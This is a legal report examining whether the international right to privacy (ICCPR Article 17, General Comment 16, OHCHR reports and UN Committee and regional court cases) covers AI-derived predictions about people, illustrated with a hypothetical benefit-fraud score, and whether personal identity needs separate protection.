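# The right to privacy and the protection of personal identity in international human rights law, applied to AI and personal data

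## What the treaties say and what a prediction about a person is

The right to privacy in international human rights law protects people against interference in their private lives that is arbitrary or has no basis in law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights set it out in 1948, a worldwide treaty followed in 1966, and regional treaties in Europe and the Americas also include it. UN bodies and courts have since read the right to cover more than correspondence and the home. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) linked it to "human autonomy and personal identity" in its 2021 report on artificial intelligence, *The right to privacy in the digital age*.

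Most of the older disputes concerned information taken from a person, as when a police officer tapped a telephone or an official opened a letter. AI systems raise a different problem because they can infer information that the person never disclosed. An agency can use ordinary administrative records to guess at someone's health or estimate how likely they are to break a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether the privacy articles already cover such guesses, whether people need new rights against them, and whether courts should read the old right more narrowly than they now do.

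### The wording

Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects everyone against "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and against attacks on honour and reputation. It also gives everyone the right to legal protection against both. The Declaration is a resolution that the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1948 as "a common standard of achievement", and states did not ratify it.

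The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) created binding obligations. The General Assembly adopted it on 16 December 1966, and it entered into force on 23 March 1976. By 2024 it had 174 states parties, according to *International Human Rights* (Alston, 2024). Article 17 of the Covenant repeats Article 12 of the Universal Declaration almost word for word but widens the prohibition to "arbitrary or unlawful interference". Its second paragraph gives everyone "the right to the protection of the law against such interference or attacks". Article 2 requires each state to respect and ensure these rights, which includes passing the necessary laws and providing a remedy for violations.

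The European counterpart is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a right to "respect for his private and family life, his home" and correspondence. Its second paragraph lists the aims for which a state may interfere. Utrecht University's *Article 12*, a short guide to the Declaration, describes how quickly the European drafters adopted the idea. In the Americas, Article 11 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects privacy. In October 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on it, together with the articles on information and judicial protection, to recognise a right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's authority to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The EJIL: Talk! blog commentary *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination* treats that ruling as a turning point. Treaties on children, migrant workers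 and persons with disabilities also have privacy articles. For Africa, OHCHR lists the charter on children's rights, not the general human rights charter.

No treaty names a right to a private identity. The Covenant comes nearest in separate guarantees, such as recognition as a person before the law (Article 16) and a child's right to a name and to acquire a nationality (Article 24). The Convention on the Rights of the Child uses the word "identity", but connects it with nationality, name and family relations. "Private identity" is shorthand here for the aspects of who a person is that they may shape for themselves and disclose or withhold, such as their sexuality, their beliefs or an illness they have told nobody about. Anyone who wants international law to protect it must either show that the right to privacy covers it or argue for a new protection.

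### Who interprets the texts, and with what authority

The privacy articles are a sentence or two long, so most of the law applied in practice comes from how others have interpreted them. Those interpreters do not have equal authority.

The main body for the Covenant is the Human Rights Committee, made up of 18 experts whom the states parties elect and who sit in a personal capacity. They work part time, which Alston puts at three sessions and 13 weeks a year, for a token payment of one dollar. The Committee reviews reports from states and publishes general comments, which are its interpretations of the treaty. The Covenant expressly empowers it to send states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate" and lets states respond. The Committee also decides individuals' complaints against states that have accepted an optional protocol, in decisions called Views. Neither general comments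 nor Views bind a state in the way a court judgment does. Some commentators call the Committee "quasi-judicial", and Alston asks students whether the label suits an unpaid body that holds no formal hearings.

States therefore vary in how seriously they take the UN Human Rights Committee's decisions. In July 2017 the Committee found, in *Revised Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017), that the Netherlands had violated the right to privacy by taking DNA from a convicted child. Dutch prosecutors kept ordering such samples automatically, and in March 2026 the UN Human Rights Committee (2026) had to decide the same question again for G.T.V.B., a complainant who turned 14 only after the Committee had adopted the earlier Views. The Committee does follow up on its most urgent country recommendations, grading states from A to E on how they respond. The *Yearbook 2024* of the CCPR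 Centre, an organisation that supports the Committee's work, reports a gradual rise in A grades, but also a backlog of complaints that a UN cash shortage has made worse.

OHCHR, the UN's human rights secretariat, writes reports when states ask for them. These reports are legal analysis and have no binding force. The Human Rights Council, which is made up of governments and is separate from the Committee, appoints independent experts called Special Rapporteurs to report on one subject each. It created a mandate on privacy in March 2015, after a campaign that Privacy International took part in and describes in *Recognition of Privacy in UN Human Rights Mechanisms*. The current holder, Ana Brian Nougrères, told the Council in March 2026 that existing legal frameworks do not deal adequately with cross-border collection of personal data (CADE, *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps in global collection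 of personal data*, 2026).

Diplomats show the difference in rank through their wording. In its latest resolution on the subject, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024), the UN General Assembly recalled the Committee's general comment on privacy "with appreciation", noted OHCHR's reports "with interest", and only took note of the Special Rapporteurs' reports.

Regional courts have stronger legal authority. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state that lost the case, and a committee of governments supervises how the state carries it out. This supervision can continue for years. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)137* (2011), which concerns a Dutch man whose conviction rested on an unlawfully intercepted telephone call, came seven years after the judgment. A European judgment creates no duty for a state outside the European Convention, though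 UN bodies often cite such judgments as guidance.

The UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 17, *General Comment 16* (1988), predates the web. Contributors to a 2014 OHCHR consultation urged the Committee to update it, and the General Assembly has since noted the "vast technological leaps" that followed its adoption. The Committee's current drafting work is instead on freedom of association, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026).

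### The test for a violation

The UN Human Rights Committee first asks whether there is an interference, meaning an act that affects a person's privacy and is a violation unless the state can justify it. The threshold is low. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights activist in Hobart, challenged provisions of the Tasmanian criminal code that punished sex between consenting men in private. The police had charged nobody under them for years. The Committee still held that the provisions interfered with his privacy by remaining in force, since a policy of not prosecuting could change. OHCHR applied similar reasoning to data in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), which says that collecting and keeping communications data is an interference even if nobody ever looks at them. It is still disputed whether deriving a new fact from data already held is a further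 interference.

To be lawful under General Comment 16, an interference with privacy must have a basis in law, and that law must itself comply with the Covenant. The law must also "specify in detail the precise circumstances" in which officials may interfere, and the designated authority must decide "on a case-by-case basis". In *Antonius Cornelis Van Hulst v. Netherlands* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that an interference is not "unlawful" if it complies with domestic law as the national courts interpret it. In 2014, OHCHR read the same general comment more strictly and concluded that a measure valid under national law is still "unlawful" if that law conflicts with the Covenant. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a measure that counts as lawful can still violate the Covenant if it is arbitrary.

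The protection in Article 17 depends mostly on the word "arbitrary", which the article does not define. Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 22 of the Covenant each contain a limitation clause, which lists the grounds on which a state may restrict the right. Article 19, for instance, permits only those restrictions on expression that are provided by law and necessary for stated aims such as national security. Article 17 has no such clause, and the words "legitimate aim", "necessary" and "proportionate" do not occur in it. In *Toonen*, the Tasmanian authorities argued from this absence that moral questions were a matter for domestic decision.

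The Committee rejected the argument. Between 1988 and 2014, the Committee and OHCHR supplied the missing requirements through interpretation. General Comment 16 established in 1988 that even an interference provided for by law can be arbitrary, and that it must be "reasonable in the particular circumstances". In *Toonen* the Committee took reasonableness to imply that an interference must be proportional to the end sought and necessary in the circumstances. Proportionality means that the interference burdens the person no more than its aim warrants. In *Van Hulst* the Committee repeated this test and tied it to a legitimate purpose, the fight against crime. In 2014 OHCHR added that the measure must be the least intrusive available, must have some chance of achieving its goal, and must leave the essence of the right intact, and that the state bears the burden of proof.

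That last step is the most open to challenge. OHCHR took the least-intrusive requirement from the Committee's general comment on freedom of movement, a right whose article, unlike Article 17, has a limitation clause. *Toonen* was also less contested than its fame suggests. Australia's federal government conceded the violation and itself proposed reading "reasonable" as "proportional to the purpose"; only Tasmania resisted. One Committee member, Bertil Wennergren, wrote separately that Article 17 in principle lets a state interfere by law on grounds of its own choosing, as long as it respects the rest of the Covenant. He found a violation through the right to equality instead. Later practice has nonetheless settled on the majority's reading. In *Van Hulst*, the Netherlands argued that its measure was proportionate, not that proportionality was irrelevant.

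Two Dutch cases show how the Committee applies the test. In *Van Hulst*, the police tapped the telephone of a lawyer whom they suspected of crimes and recorded his calls with a client, Van Hulst, who then became a suspect himself. The Committee found no violation. An investigating judge had authorised the tap in writing, and the trial court had separated the calls in which the man acted as a lawyer from those in which he was a suspect, and had excluded the former from evidence. In the G.T.V.B. case, the measure was also lawful and its aim legitimate, but the Committee found it disproportionate and therefore arbitrary. *Netherlands violated child's right to privacy through DNA storage, UN committee rules* (2026), a UN press release carried by DevelopmentAid, reports that a boy of 14 was sentenced to 40 hours of community service, half of it suspended, for theft-related offences, and that the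 state could keep his DNA profile for up to 30 years in serious cases. The prosecutor's order followed automatically from the type of sentence, with no distinction between children and adults. The outcomes depended largely on whether anybody had weighed the individual case, and systems built to process people in bulk may struggle to show this.

### From records to a score

In this report, personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An inference is a statement about a person that is derived from other data rather than supplied by that person. A prediction is an inference with a probability attached, and it may concern a present trait ("probably diabetic") or a future act.

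In a hypothetical case, a woman claims housing benefit from an agency that knows her address history, her income, and which appointments she has kept. The agency has also built a predictive system from the files of, say, 50,000 past claimants. Each file contains the same kinds of facts and a label showing whether investigators recorded fraud. A learning algorithm gives every fact a weight, computes a score for each file, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights until the two match as closely as it can get them. If investigators recorded fraud more often among people who moved house often, for whatever reason, the algorithm will give moving house a positive weight, even though nobody wrote a rule that people who move often are dishonest.

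The agency then applies the finished formula to the new claimant. In one common and simple type of model, the system adds up a total *z* and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the learned formula is *z* = −3.0 + 0.6 × (moves in the past two years) + 0.5 × (missed appointments) + 1.1 if income is irregular. The claimant has moved three times, missed two appointments and has irregular income. Her total is −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 + 1.1 = 0.9, and her score for "likely fraud" is 0.71. If the agency investigates everyone who scores above 0.7, it will investigate her, but with one fewer missed appointment she would have scored 0.60 and not been investigated.

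If the model fits its data well, a score of 0.71 means that about 71 in 100 past claimants with a record like hers had a fraud label. The score describes people who resemble her on three measures and contains no evidence of anything she did. Real systems use far more facts and more complex formulas, and their operators often cannot explain a given score.

If some of the old files also contain a diagnosis, the agency can use the same records to train a second model to recognise the pattern of missed appointments and broken employment that tends to accompany depression. The model may give the claimant a score of 0.64 for a depressive illness, even though she has told the agency nothing about her health and may never have seen a doctor about it. OHCHR's 2021 report warns of far-reaching inferences about people's "mental and physical condition", and of faulty outputs that flag someone as having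 committed welfare fraud.

Her address and appointments are personal data that she supplied or the agency recorded. The two scores are predictions, but they also fit the definition of personal data because they relate to an identifiable person. However, she cannot check a score of 0.64 the way she could check the spelling of her street name.

Under the Committee's test, the agency would need a law that permits this scoring in some detail. General Comment 16 also requires a case-by-case decision, which is hard to reconcile with a model that scores every claimant overnight. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the agency would still have to show that the score helps to find fraud, that random checks or a simple question to the claimant would not work as well, and that the burden on people it wrongly flags is proportionate. The guess about depression is harder to defend, because General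 Comment 16 lets public authorities call only for information about private life that is "essential in the interests of society", and an agency that pays housing benefit does not obviously need to know who is depressed.

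## The view that the existing right to privacy already covers AI

The UN human rights bodies treat AI mostly as a new way of doing things that Article 17 already regulates. On their reading, the woman in the housing example needs no new right, because her health is part of her private life and a score for depression is information about her health. An agency that produces or uses the score therefore has to pass the same test as a police force that taps a telephone. Governments don't have to amend a treaty, but they still have to write domestic laws, and judges and the Human Rights Committee have to apply the test to particular systems.

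The argument draws on a 1988 text about computer files, a series of OHCHR reports, a General Assembly resolution and three decisions about stored DNA and fingerprints. These sources vary a good deal in authority. The Committee has worked out how the test applies to data that officials take from people, but the statement that the right also covers information derived about them comes from OHCHR.

### Computer files in 1988

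In paragraph 10 of General Comment 16, adopted on 8 April 1988, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that States need laws to control how officials and private organisations collect personal information and store it on computers. States must also keep information about private life from people whom the law does not authorise to have it, and prevent its use for purposes incompatible with the Covenant. Everyone should be able to find out, in an intelligible form, what personal data automatic files hold about them, why, and who controls those files. If the data are incorrect, or were collected or processed unlawfully, the person should be able to request correction or deletion.

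Under these rights, the housing claimant could ask whether the agency holds a depression score about her, what purpose it serves and which other bodies control the file. If no law permits the agency to score people's health, she could ask for the score to be deleted without disputing its accuracy, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for deletion.

Other parts of the paragraph fit predictions badly. The right to correction applies to incorrect data, and it is unclear when a probability is incorrect. Even if the claimant is not depressed, 0.64 may be what the formula yields for someone with her record. The right of access concerns stored data, so an agency might argue that it does not cover a score the agency computes, uses and discards within a second. The Committee also wrote nothing in 1988 about explaining an automated decision or having a human make the decision again.

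Joseph Cannataci, the first Special Rapporteur on privacy, tried to close these gaps in his final report, *Artificial intelligence and privacy, and children's privacy* (Cannataci, 2021). He repeated the 1988 right to learn about automatic files almost word for word and then built on it. In his view, people should have access to the results of the processing as well as the data that went in, and should learn how those results might affect them. Anyone with reasonable doubts about an AI decision should be able to request one from a human. Operators should document incorrect results and delete them after using them for correction or investigation. They should also assess the risks to human rights and data protection before putting any system into use, even as a test.

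Cannataci also said that any use of a system beyond the purpose its makers designed and documented it for needs a new legal assessment. This is stricter than the 1988 rule against purposes "incompatible with the Covenant". It would stop the housing agency from turning its fraud records into a depression detector merely because it already had the data. Cannataci offered these requirements as guidance for domestic standards, based on the Universal Declaration and reflecting its "spirit", and did not derive each one from the wording of Article 17, so a government that accepts the article could still reject the right to a human decision.

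### From metadata to derived information

OHCHR's position on predictions developed from its work on telephone records. Governments had long argued that metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, deserved less protection than the content of a call. OHCHR answered in its 2014 report, which its 2018 report quotes, that aggregated metadata can reveal more about a person's behaviour, relationships, preferences and identity than the content would. This moved attention from the type of data to what an analyst can learn from them, including things that nobody mentioned in any call.

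In 2018 OHCHR generalised the point, writing that informational privacy covers information that "exists or can be derived" about a person and the decisions that others base on it. It also extended its 2014 position on collected communications data to the mere generation of data about someone's identity, family or life, which it said affects privacy because the person loses some control over the information. On that reasoning, the agency affects the claimant's privacy as soon as it computes her score. The office also held that privacy still protects information people have made public, so a government must justify collecting and analysing social media posts.

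OHCHR applied this to AI in its 2021 report. It repeated the phrase about derived information alongside "the freedom to make decisions about one's identity", and wrote that many inferences and predictions deeply affect people's autonomy and their right to establish details of their identity. It could cite the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and a 2002 European judgment on the legal recognition of a transgender woman for the link between privacy and identity. There is also a separate line of cases on identity, including the Human Rights Committee's on names and gender.

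OHCHR has much less support for the phrase "can be derived". In 2021 and 2025 it cited only its own 2018 report, and in 2018 it cited nothing. The reading is still sensible. General Comment 16 protects information "concerning a person's private life" and sets no condition on how the holder obtained it. An official who correctly guesses that a claimant is depressed knows the same thing as one who has read her medical file. The article would also cover a wrong guess, even if it seems to reveal nothing about her, because the Committee's paragraph on computers gives people a right to have incorrect data corrected. That right would make no sense if false information fell outside the article.

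The 2021 report is most persuasive where OHCHR draws specific conclusions from the ordinary test. An AI assessment should not by itself give police reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. Systems meant to read emotions from faces lack a solid scientific basis, so using them to select people for police stops puts several rights at risk. A state that demands biometric identification from welfare recipients and offers no alternative acts disproportionately. Before it adds an AI surveillance tool, a state must also consider the effect of the tools it already has. Necessity and proportionality can rule out a practice altogether, and OHCHR called for a ban on social scoring by governments on this basis.

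One recommendation appears to count against this view. OHCHR suggested that data protection laws "could impose limitations" on the types of data that anyone may infer, and that legislators should consider a right to a meaningful explanation. If Article 17 already contained these limits, states would seem to have no choice about imposing them. Supporters of the view would probably reply that the article's second paragraph requires states to protect people by law but leaves them some choice in how they do it. That reply is sound, but it means that a person in a state with no such law has only the general test to rely on.

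### Unequal privacy

Four years later, OHCHR added the Covenant's guarantees of equality to the argument in *El derecho a la privacidad en la era digital* (2025), the Spanish version of its report on discrimination and the unequal enjoyment of privacy. The report distinguishes informational privacy from privacy in one's decisions, over one's body, and in communicating and associating with others. A prediction may affect several of these at once. In one of the report's examples, a child protection agency's risk model wrongly leads to an investigation of a disabled father. The agency has drawn a conclusion about him and intruded on how he lives with his child.

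Under the legal test set out by OHCHR, differential treatment is discriminatory if its purpose or result is to impair people's equal enjoyment of their rights, unless it has a reasonable and objective justification, with a legitimate aim and proportionate effects. The list of prohibited grounds is open-ended, and the UN committee on economic and social rights has recognised disability, health and economic and social situation among them. In the housing example, the model gives weight to how often people move. If poor or disabled claimants move more often than others, the claimant could challenge the formula without showing that anybody meant to disadvantage them. However, she would need figures on who gets flagged, which the agency holds.

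According to OHCHR, developers may reduce the differences in how well facial recognition works for people of different skin tone and sex, but an accurate tool would still be used mostly on poor and marginalised communities, because authorities have historically aimed surveillance at them. The office describes the same pattern in predictive policing, where past bias in arrests and police records shapes the output. It finds migrants especially exposed, since border authorities may combine biometric, health and social media data from agencies, companies and other states. People in these groups have less privacy than others even when the predictions about them are correct.

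### What governments have accepted

Governments came close to endorsing this view in December 2024. In resolution 79/175, the UN General Assembly recognised that AI can pose serious risks to privacy, particularly when used for profiling, classification, "behaviour prediction or scoring of individuals". It also recognised that discussion of the right to privacy should rest on "existing international and domestic legal obligations". This wording appears to favour applying existing law over replacing it, and it comes from states rather than their expert advisers.

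Both statements are in the preamble, which creates no commitments, and the operative part is worded more cautiously. In it, the General Assembly calls on states to protect people from privacy violations caused by profiling and machine learning, and to review their laws on automated decision-making regularly. It only asks them to "consider" adopting data protection legislation, and only "encourages" them to stop using AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. It also accepts that avoiding the risks may require new regulation as well as changes to existing regulation. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

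### The test applied to stored bodies

The Committee's decisions on DNA and fingerprints are the best evidence that the old article can deal with large databases. One of them, G.T.V.B. v. Netherlands, is the case of the 14-year-old with the 40-hour sentence. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2026), the boy was convicted on 4 April 2018. In July the prosecutor ordered a DNA sample under the Dutch statute on convicted persons, and in August the police swabbed the inside of his cheek. He objected the next day, and a district court dismissed his objection in October. The Committee later condemned the measure.

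The Committee first held that collecting cells in order to analyse them and store the result for future investigations was "sufficiently intrusive" to be an interference with privacy, and the Netherlands agreed. The legal basis and the aim were settled in the state's favour, which left the question of proportionality. The government argued that a cheek swab is a very minor intrusion, that the database holds profiles in coded form without names, and that no other tool works as well. It added that the boy had already received community service for similar offences in 2016 and 2017.

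The Committee weighed against this his very young age at the time of the offences and the length of storage, which was 20 years even for less serious offences. More than seven years after the swab, when he was 22, it found a violation "despite his perceived recidivism". The Netherlands must compensate him, remove his profile from the database, and change its law or practice to prevent similar violations.

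N.K. v. Netherlands, published as the UN Human Rights Committee's *Revised Views adopted by the Committee* (2018), goes further than its predecessor. It concerned a girl born in 1994 whom a court had sentenced to 36 hours of community service for verbal aggression and theft. An appeal court reduced the sentence to a fine of 100 euros, noting that it was her first offence, and the authorities destroyed her DNA profile. The Committee still found a violation, because the interference had already taken place and the state had not explained why it needed her DNA given what she had done.

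Two members disagreed in part or in whole. Yadh Ben Achour argued that the Dutch system had corrected itself and that the case should be judged as a whole, not only by what happened when the sample was taken. Yuval Shany thought that the juvenile court had already considered the girl's age in sentencing her, though he accepted that the way the police took the sample may have violated Article 17. In G.T.V.B. the complainant was a repeat offender, and the district court had considered his age, even though it held that the statute left no room for a further weighing of interests. The Committee still found against the state, and the only separate opinion supported the result. Considering a person's circumstances therefore does not justify a measure that burdens them too heavily.

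Madhewoo v. Mauritius extends the reasoning to people who are not suspected of anything. A 67-year-old man complained about the identity card scheme that Mauritius adopted in 2013, which stored each holder's fingerprints on the card. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's press release *Mauritius* (2021), there were not sufficient guarantees that this biometric data would be secure. Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy* explains that the state had supplied too little information about its protective measures for the Committee to conclude otherwise. The Committee based its finding on the risk of abuse, without proof that anyone had abused the data. Two members, Furuya Shuichi and Gentian Zyberi, dissented, according to the UN's record of the *Views adopted by the Committee* (2021).

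All three decisions bear on scoring systems. After N.K., an agency that deletes a wrong score when someone complains must still justify having produced it. After Madhewoo, a government that cannot describe its safeguards may lose for that reason alone, which would be a problem for one that bought its model from a company and never saw how it works. Madhewoo does not automatically apply to scoring, however, because the guarantees missing in Mauritius concerned data security rather than the quality of predictions.

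G.T.V.B. is the closest case to the housing example. The Dutch authorities used a sentence of 40 hours as a rough sign of how serious an offender was, much as the housing agency uses a score of 0.7. The boy's lawyer pointed out that the difference between 39 and 40 hours may come down to rounding. He also argued that the database labels children as potential repeat offenders, which could harm their development. The Committee did not rule on this second argument, which is the one a person with a risk score would most want to make. Both Dutch cases also depended heavily on age, which an adult benefit claimant cannot rely on.

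The Committee's reasoning in N.K. provides one link between stored samples and derived facts. To explain why taking DNA is an interference, the Committee adopted a passage from S. and Marper v. United Kingdom in which the European Court stressed that cells contain sensitive information, including about health. No one had tested the girl's sample for disease, so part of the intrusion lay in what somebody could later learn from it.

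### The age of the text and the authority of the decisions

Critics point first to the age of General Comment 16, which was drafted in the 1980s. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Informational privacy in the digital age* argues that modern technology has made the meaning of "interference" less certain, because states and companies now combine information on a scale the drafters could not have imagined. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations repeated the call for a new general comment in its submission to OHCHR in April 2018.

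Both groups wanted a new interpretation of Article 17, not a new article, so their criticism is compatible with the view that the right already covers AI. The Committee has also applied the 1988 text to DNA databases, which the text never mentions. But the critics are right that the text is outdated. It says that states should prohibit electronic surveillance and wire-tapping, without exception, yet in 2004 the Committee accepted a judge-authorised telephone tap in Van Hulst. A government official who read only the general comment would get the law on surveillance wrong and would find nothing on inference. A new comment could state when inferring a fact about someone counts as an interference.

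A new general comment on privacy is unlikely to come soon, because the draft on freedom of association is ahead of it and had only been through a first reading by March 2026, according to UN Geneva. The Committee's autumn 2025 session was cancelled because of the UN's financial crisis, and its rapporteur, Ivan Šimonović, warned that the Committee could not fully carry out its mandate if the funding problems continued. In the meantime, the Committee can develop the law through individual complaints. In its two most recent sessions it decided 72 of them on the merits and found violations in 71. But G.T.V.B. waited more than six years for a decision, long enough for an agency to replace its scoring model several times.

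The other common objection is that little of this material is binding. Article 17 itself binds every state party, but the weight of its interpretations is contested. In G.T.V.B., as in Van Hulst, the Netherlands did not dispute the test and argued only that it had met it. N.K. had also changed Dutch practice. In April 2018, the justice minister cited that decision in announcing plans to exempt minors with sentences of up to 39 hours and to halve storage periods for the rest. According to the government, a 2020 Supreme Court judgment then required that a convicted child's age be taken into account, and prosecutors adopted a framework for doing so.

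The same history shows how much a government can decline to do. The minister wrote to parliament on 3 April 2018, the day before the boy's conviction, and his sentence of exactly 40 hours put him outside the planned exemption. When the Committee decided his case eight years later, it had no information on whether parliament had adopted the amendments. The Netherlands could also cite the European Court of Human Rights, which had accepted the Dutch statute in 2006 and rejected a complaint from a minor in 2009. Where the UN Committee and the Court diverge, the Committee requires more of European states.

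### The missing ruling on a prediction

None of the Committee decisions behind this view concerns a prediction by an AI system. OHCHR would have had every reason to cite one in its 2021 report on AI, but for proportionality it relied on Toonen, Van Hulst and Madhewoo. The Committee's 2026 reasoning in G.T.V.B. does not mention AI or any decision about automated scoring. The Committee decides dozens of complaints each year and may have decided one about an AI prediction, but the UN's claim that Article 17 covers predictions currently rests on OHCHR's interpretation and on analogy with stored samples.

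Someone who wanted the Committee to decide the matter would have to live in one of the 116 states that had accepted the complaints procedure by March 2026 and first exhaust domestic remedies. She would also have to know that the score exists. The 1988 right to ask what an automatic file contains would help her find out, if her country's law lets her use it and the agency kept the score.

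## The view that identity needs protection of its own

Suppose the housing claimant really is depressed. A statute permits the agency to estimate claimants' health, her score of 0.64 is stored securely, and only the officials who handle her case see it. General Comment 16 then gives her little basis for a complaint, because the information is correct, lawful and confidential. Yet every official who opens her file reads the score before hearing from her, and may decide how to treat her based on it. Some legal scholars regard this as an injury to her identity, and several of them want the law to protect identity in its own right.

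### Names and birth certificates

Identity came to be protected under Article 17 through a dispute about surnames. A.R. Coeriel and M.A.R. Aurik, two Dutch converts to Hinduism, wanted to train as priests in India. A Dutch court let them take Hindu first names in 1986, but in 1988 the Minister of Justice refused to change their surnames. Under the ministry's guidelines, people could drop a surname that was indecent, ridiculous, too common or not Dutch-sounding, and the new one could not have religious or cultural associations. The government argued that the men could call themselves whatever they liked in daily life. It also argued that Article 17 did not cover surnames, since nothing in its drafting history supported such a broad reading.

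*Coeriel et al. v. The Netherlands* (1994) concerned the Dutch state's refusal to let the complainants, both men, change their surnames. The UN Human Rights Committee had already rejected their religious freedom claim as inadmissible, so it considered only privacy, which it described as the sphere of life in which a person "can freely express his or her identity", alone or with others. Because a surname is an important part of identity, the right to privacy also covers choosing and changing one. The refusal complied with Dutch law, but the Committee thought its grounds unreasonable and therefore arbitrary. It treated the refusal as an interference with privacy even though the state had not pried into the men's lives or revealed anything about them.

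Sixteen years later, in *Leonid Raihman v. Latvia* (2010), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a name change that a state had imposed. Leonid Raihman, a member of Latvia's Jewish and Russian-speaking minorities, had used that name for nearly 40 years when the authorities issued him a passport as Leonīds Raihmans, with the spelling and ending that Latvian grammar requires. He complained of failed bank transactions and delays at border controls, and said that the new name looked neither Jewish, Russian nor Latvian. Latvia replied that it had only reproduced his name in Latvian, and that holders could have the original form entered on page 4 of the passport. The majority accepted that protecting the Latvian language after Soviet rule was a legitimate aim, but found a violation because changing the ending and sound of a surname after decades of use was disproportionate to that aim. The two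 dissenters cited European Court decisions from 2004 in Latvia's favour.

The Committee has since limited this protection. A Latvian father of Russian ethnicity wanted the registry to add a transliterated Russian form of his son's first name to the boy's birth record, as it had already done for the surname. The UN Human Rights Committee ruled his claim inadmissible in *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2024) because the authorities had not altered a name in long use and he had given no specific example of how the refusal had harmed or could harm the family. A benefit claimant who objected to a score on principle, without showing what officials had done with it, might also fail for lack of a specific example of harm.

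When G., a transgender woman, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about her birth certificate, Australia did not dispute that privacy includes identity. She had married a woman in September 2005 and completed her surgery the next month. New South Wales then refused three times to record her as female, because its law required applicants to be unmarried. Federal authorities had meanwhile given her a passport that listed her as female. Australia argued that the requirement to be unmarried kept birth records consistent with its marriage law, which recognised only unions of a man and a woman. Most of the reasoning in *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017) concerns the inconsistency between the two documents. Australia could not explain why a corrected birth certificate would upset the marriage law when a corrected passport had not. The Committee found violations of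 Article 17 and the Covenant's guarantee of equality.

G. objected to the certificate for two reasons. It revealed to anyone who asked to see it that she was transgender, and it described her as someone she was not. A scholar who wants a separate right to identity would say that only the first is a privacy complaint in the ordinary sense, but the Committee did not need to separate the two.

The turning point in Strasbourg was *Goodwin v. United Kingdom*. Christine Goodwin had undergone gender reassignment surgery in the National Health Service, but British law still treated her as a man. She had to pay national insurance contributions until 65, while women stopped at 60, and she gave up on insurance and mortgages that would have required her birth certificate. After rejecting several similar British complaints since 1986, the European Court of Human Rights (2002) held that Article 8 of the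 European Convention protects a personal sphere that includes the right to "establish details of their identity as individual human beings". The Court accepted that Goodwin suffered less daily interference than the applicant in an earlier French case. But it found that the government had shown no concrete harm to the public interest, and that society could tolerate some inconvenience so that people could live in dignity.

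These decisions firmly establish identity as part of privacy, but they are an imperfect guide to scores. In cases about a name or gender, there are good reasons to defer to the person's own account, and the state can comply by changing a document. But a claimant's statement that she is a low fraud risk does not make her one. The agency is estimating a fact that it may have a legitimate interest in knowing, and these cases do not entitle her to decide it.

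### Children who lost their families

The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) comes closest to an express right to identity. In Article 8, states undertake to respect a child's right to preserve "his or her identity, including nationality, name and family relations". If somebody illegally deprives a child of part of that identity, the state must help to restore it quickly. Argentina proposed the article after the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, whose agents had taken babies from imprisoned women and passed them to other families. According to Praduroux (2021), the treaty was also the first in international law to expressly recognise a right to know one's genetic origins. The European Court read such a right into the European Convention's privacy article at around the same time.

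The Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on Article 8 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child in *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011). In 1976, state agents seized María Claudia García, who was pregnant, in Buenos Aires and took her to Montevideo, where she gave birth and then disappeared. A policeman's family raised her daughter Macarena, who did not learn who her parents were until 2000. The American Convention does not mention a right to identity, but the Court held that Uruguay had suppressed and replaced Macarena Gelman's identity. It described identity as the set of attributes that distinguish a person as an individual in society, and found violations of several articles, including those on name, family and nationality.

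The Court went further in Advisory Opinion OC-24/17, which Costa Rica had requested. It advised in 2017 that states must let people change their name and recorded sex to match the gender identity they perceive as their own. The procedure should be based on the applicant's free and informed consent, and officials should not demand surgery or medical certificates. G. had already had surgery when she went to the UN Committee, so the Committee did not have to decide whether a state could require it.

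OC-24/17 is an advisory opinion, so it does not settle a dispute with a particular state, and neither it nor Gelman is about what an official believes about a person's health or honesty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is narrower still, since it protects only children and lists matters of civil status. Anyone looking for a legal right against a false or distorting description has to turn to Italian law.

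### The Italian right not to be misrepresented

*L'identità personale* (Pino, 2005) identifies a 1974 ruling by a judge in Rome as the first to clearly recognise a right to personal identity. The case concerned photographs of two young people who had posed in country clothes for a farmers' association. Campaigners against divorce had reused the pictures in a referendum, presumably as an image of traditional values. The two were in favour of divorce, and they were not married to each other or to anyone else. The judge protected them even though the campaign had exposed no secret and it is no insult to say that somebody opposes divorce.

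The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, defined the right to personal identity in 1985. A cigarette company's advertisement had used remarks that the oncologist Umberto Veronesi made in an interview, making him appear to favour light cigarettes. The Court held that people have an interest in being represented with their "true identity", as others know it or could know it with ordinary care and good faith. Others may not distort the intellectual, political, religious or professional character that a person has shown in social life, or that concrete and unambiguous circumstances indicate the person would show.

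Pino distinguishes the right to identity from neighbouring rights by what each protects. A name or a photograph only identifies a person. Confidentiality keeps others from learning facts they have no right to know, and honour is at stake only when an allegation is offensive. Identity concerns how a person appears in public, which a falsehood can distort even when it is not insulting.

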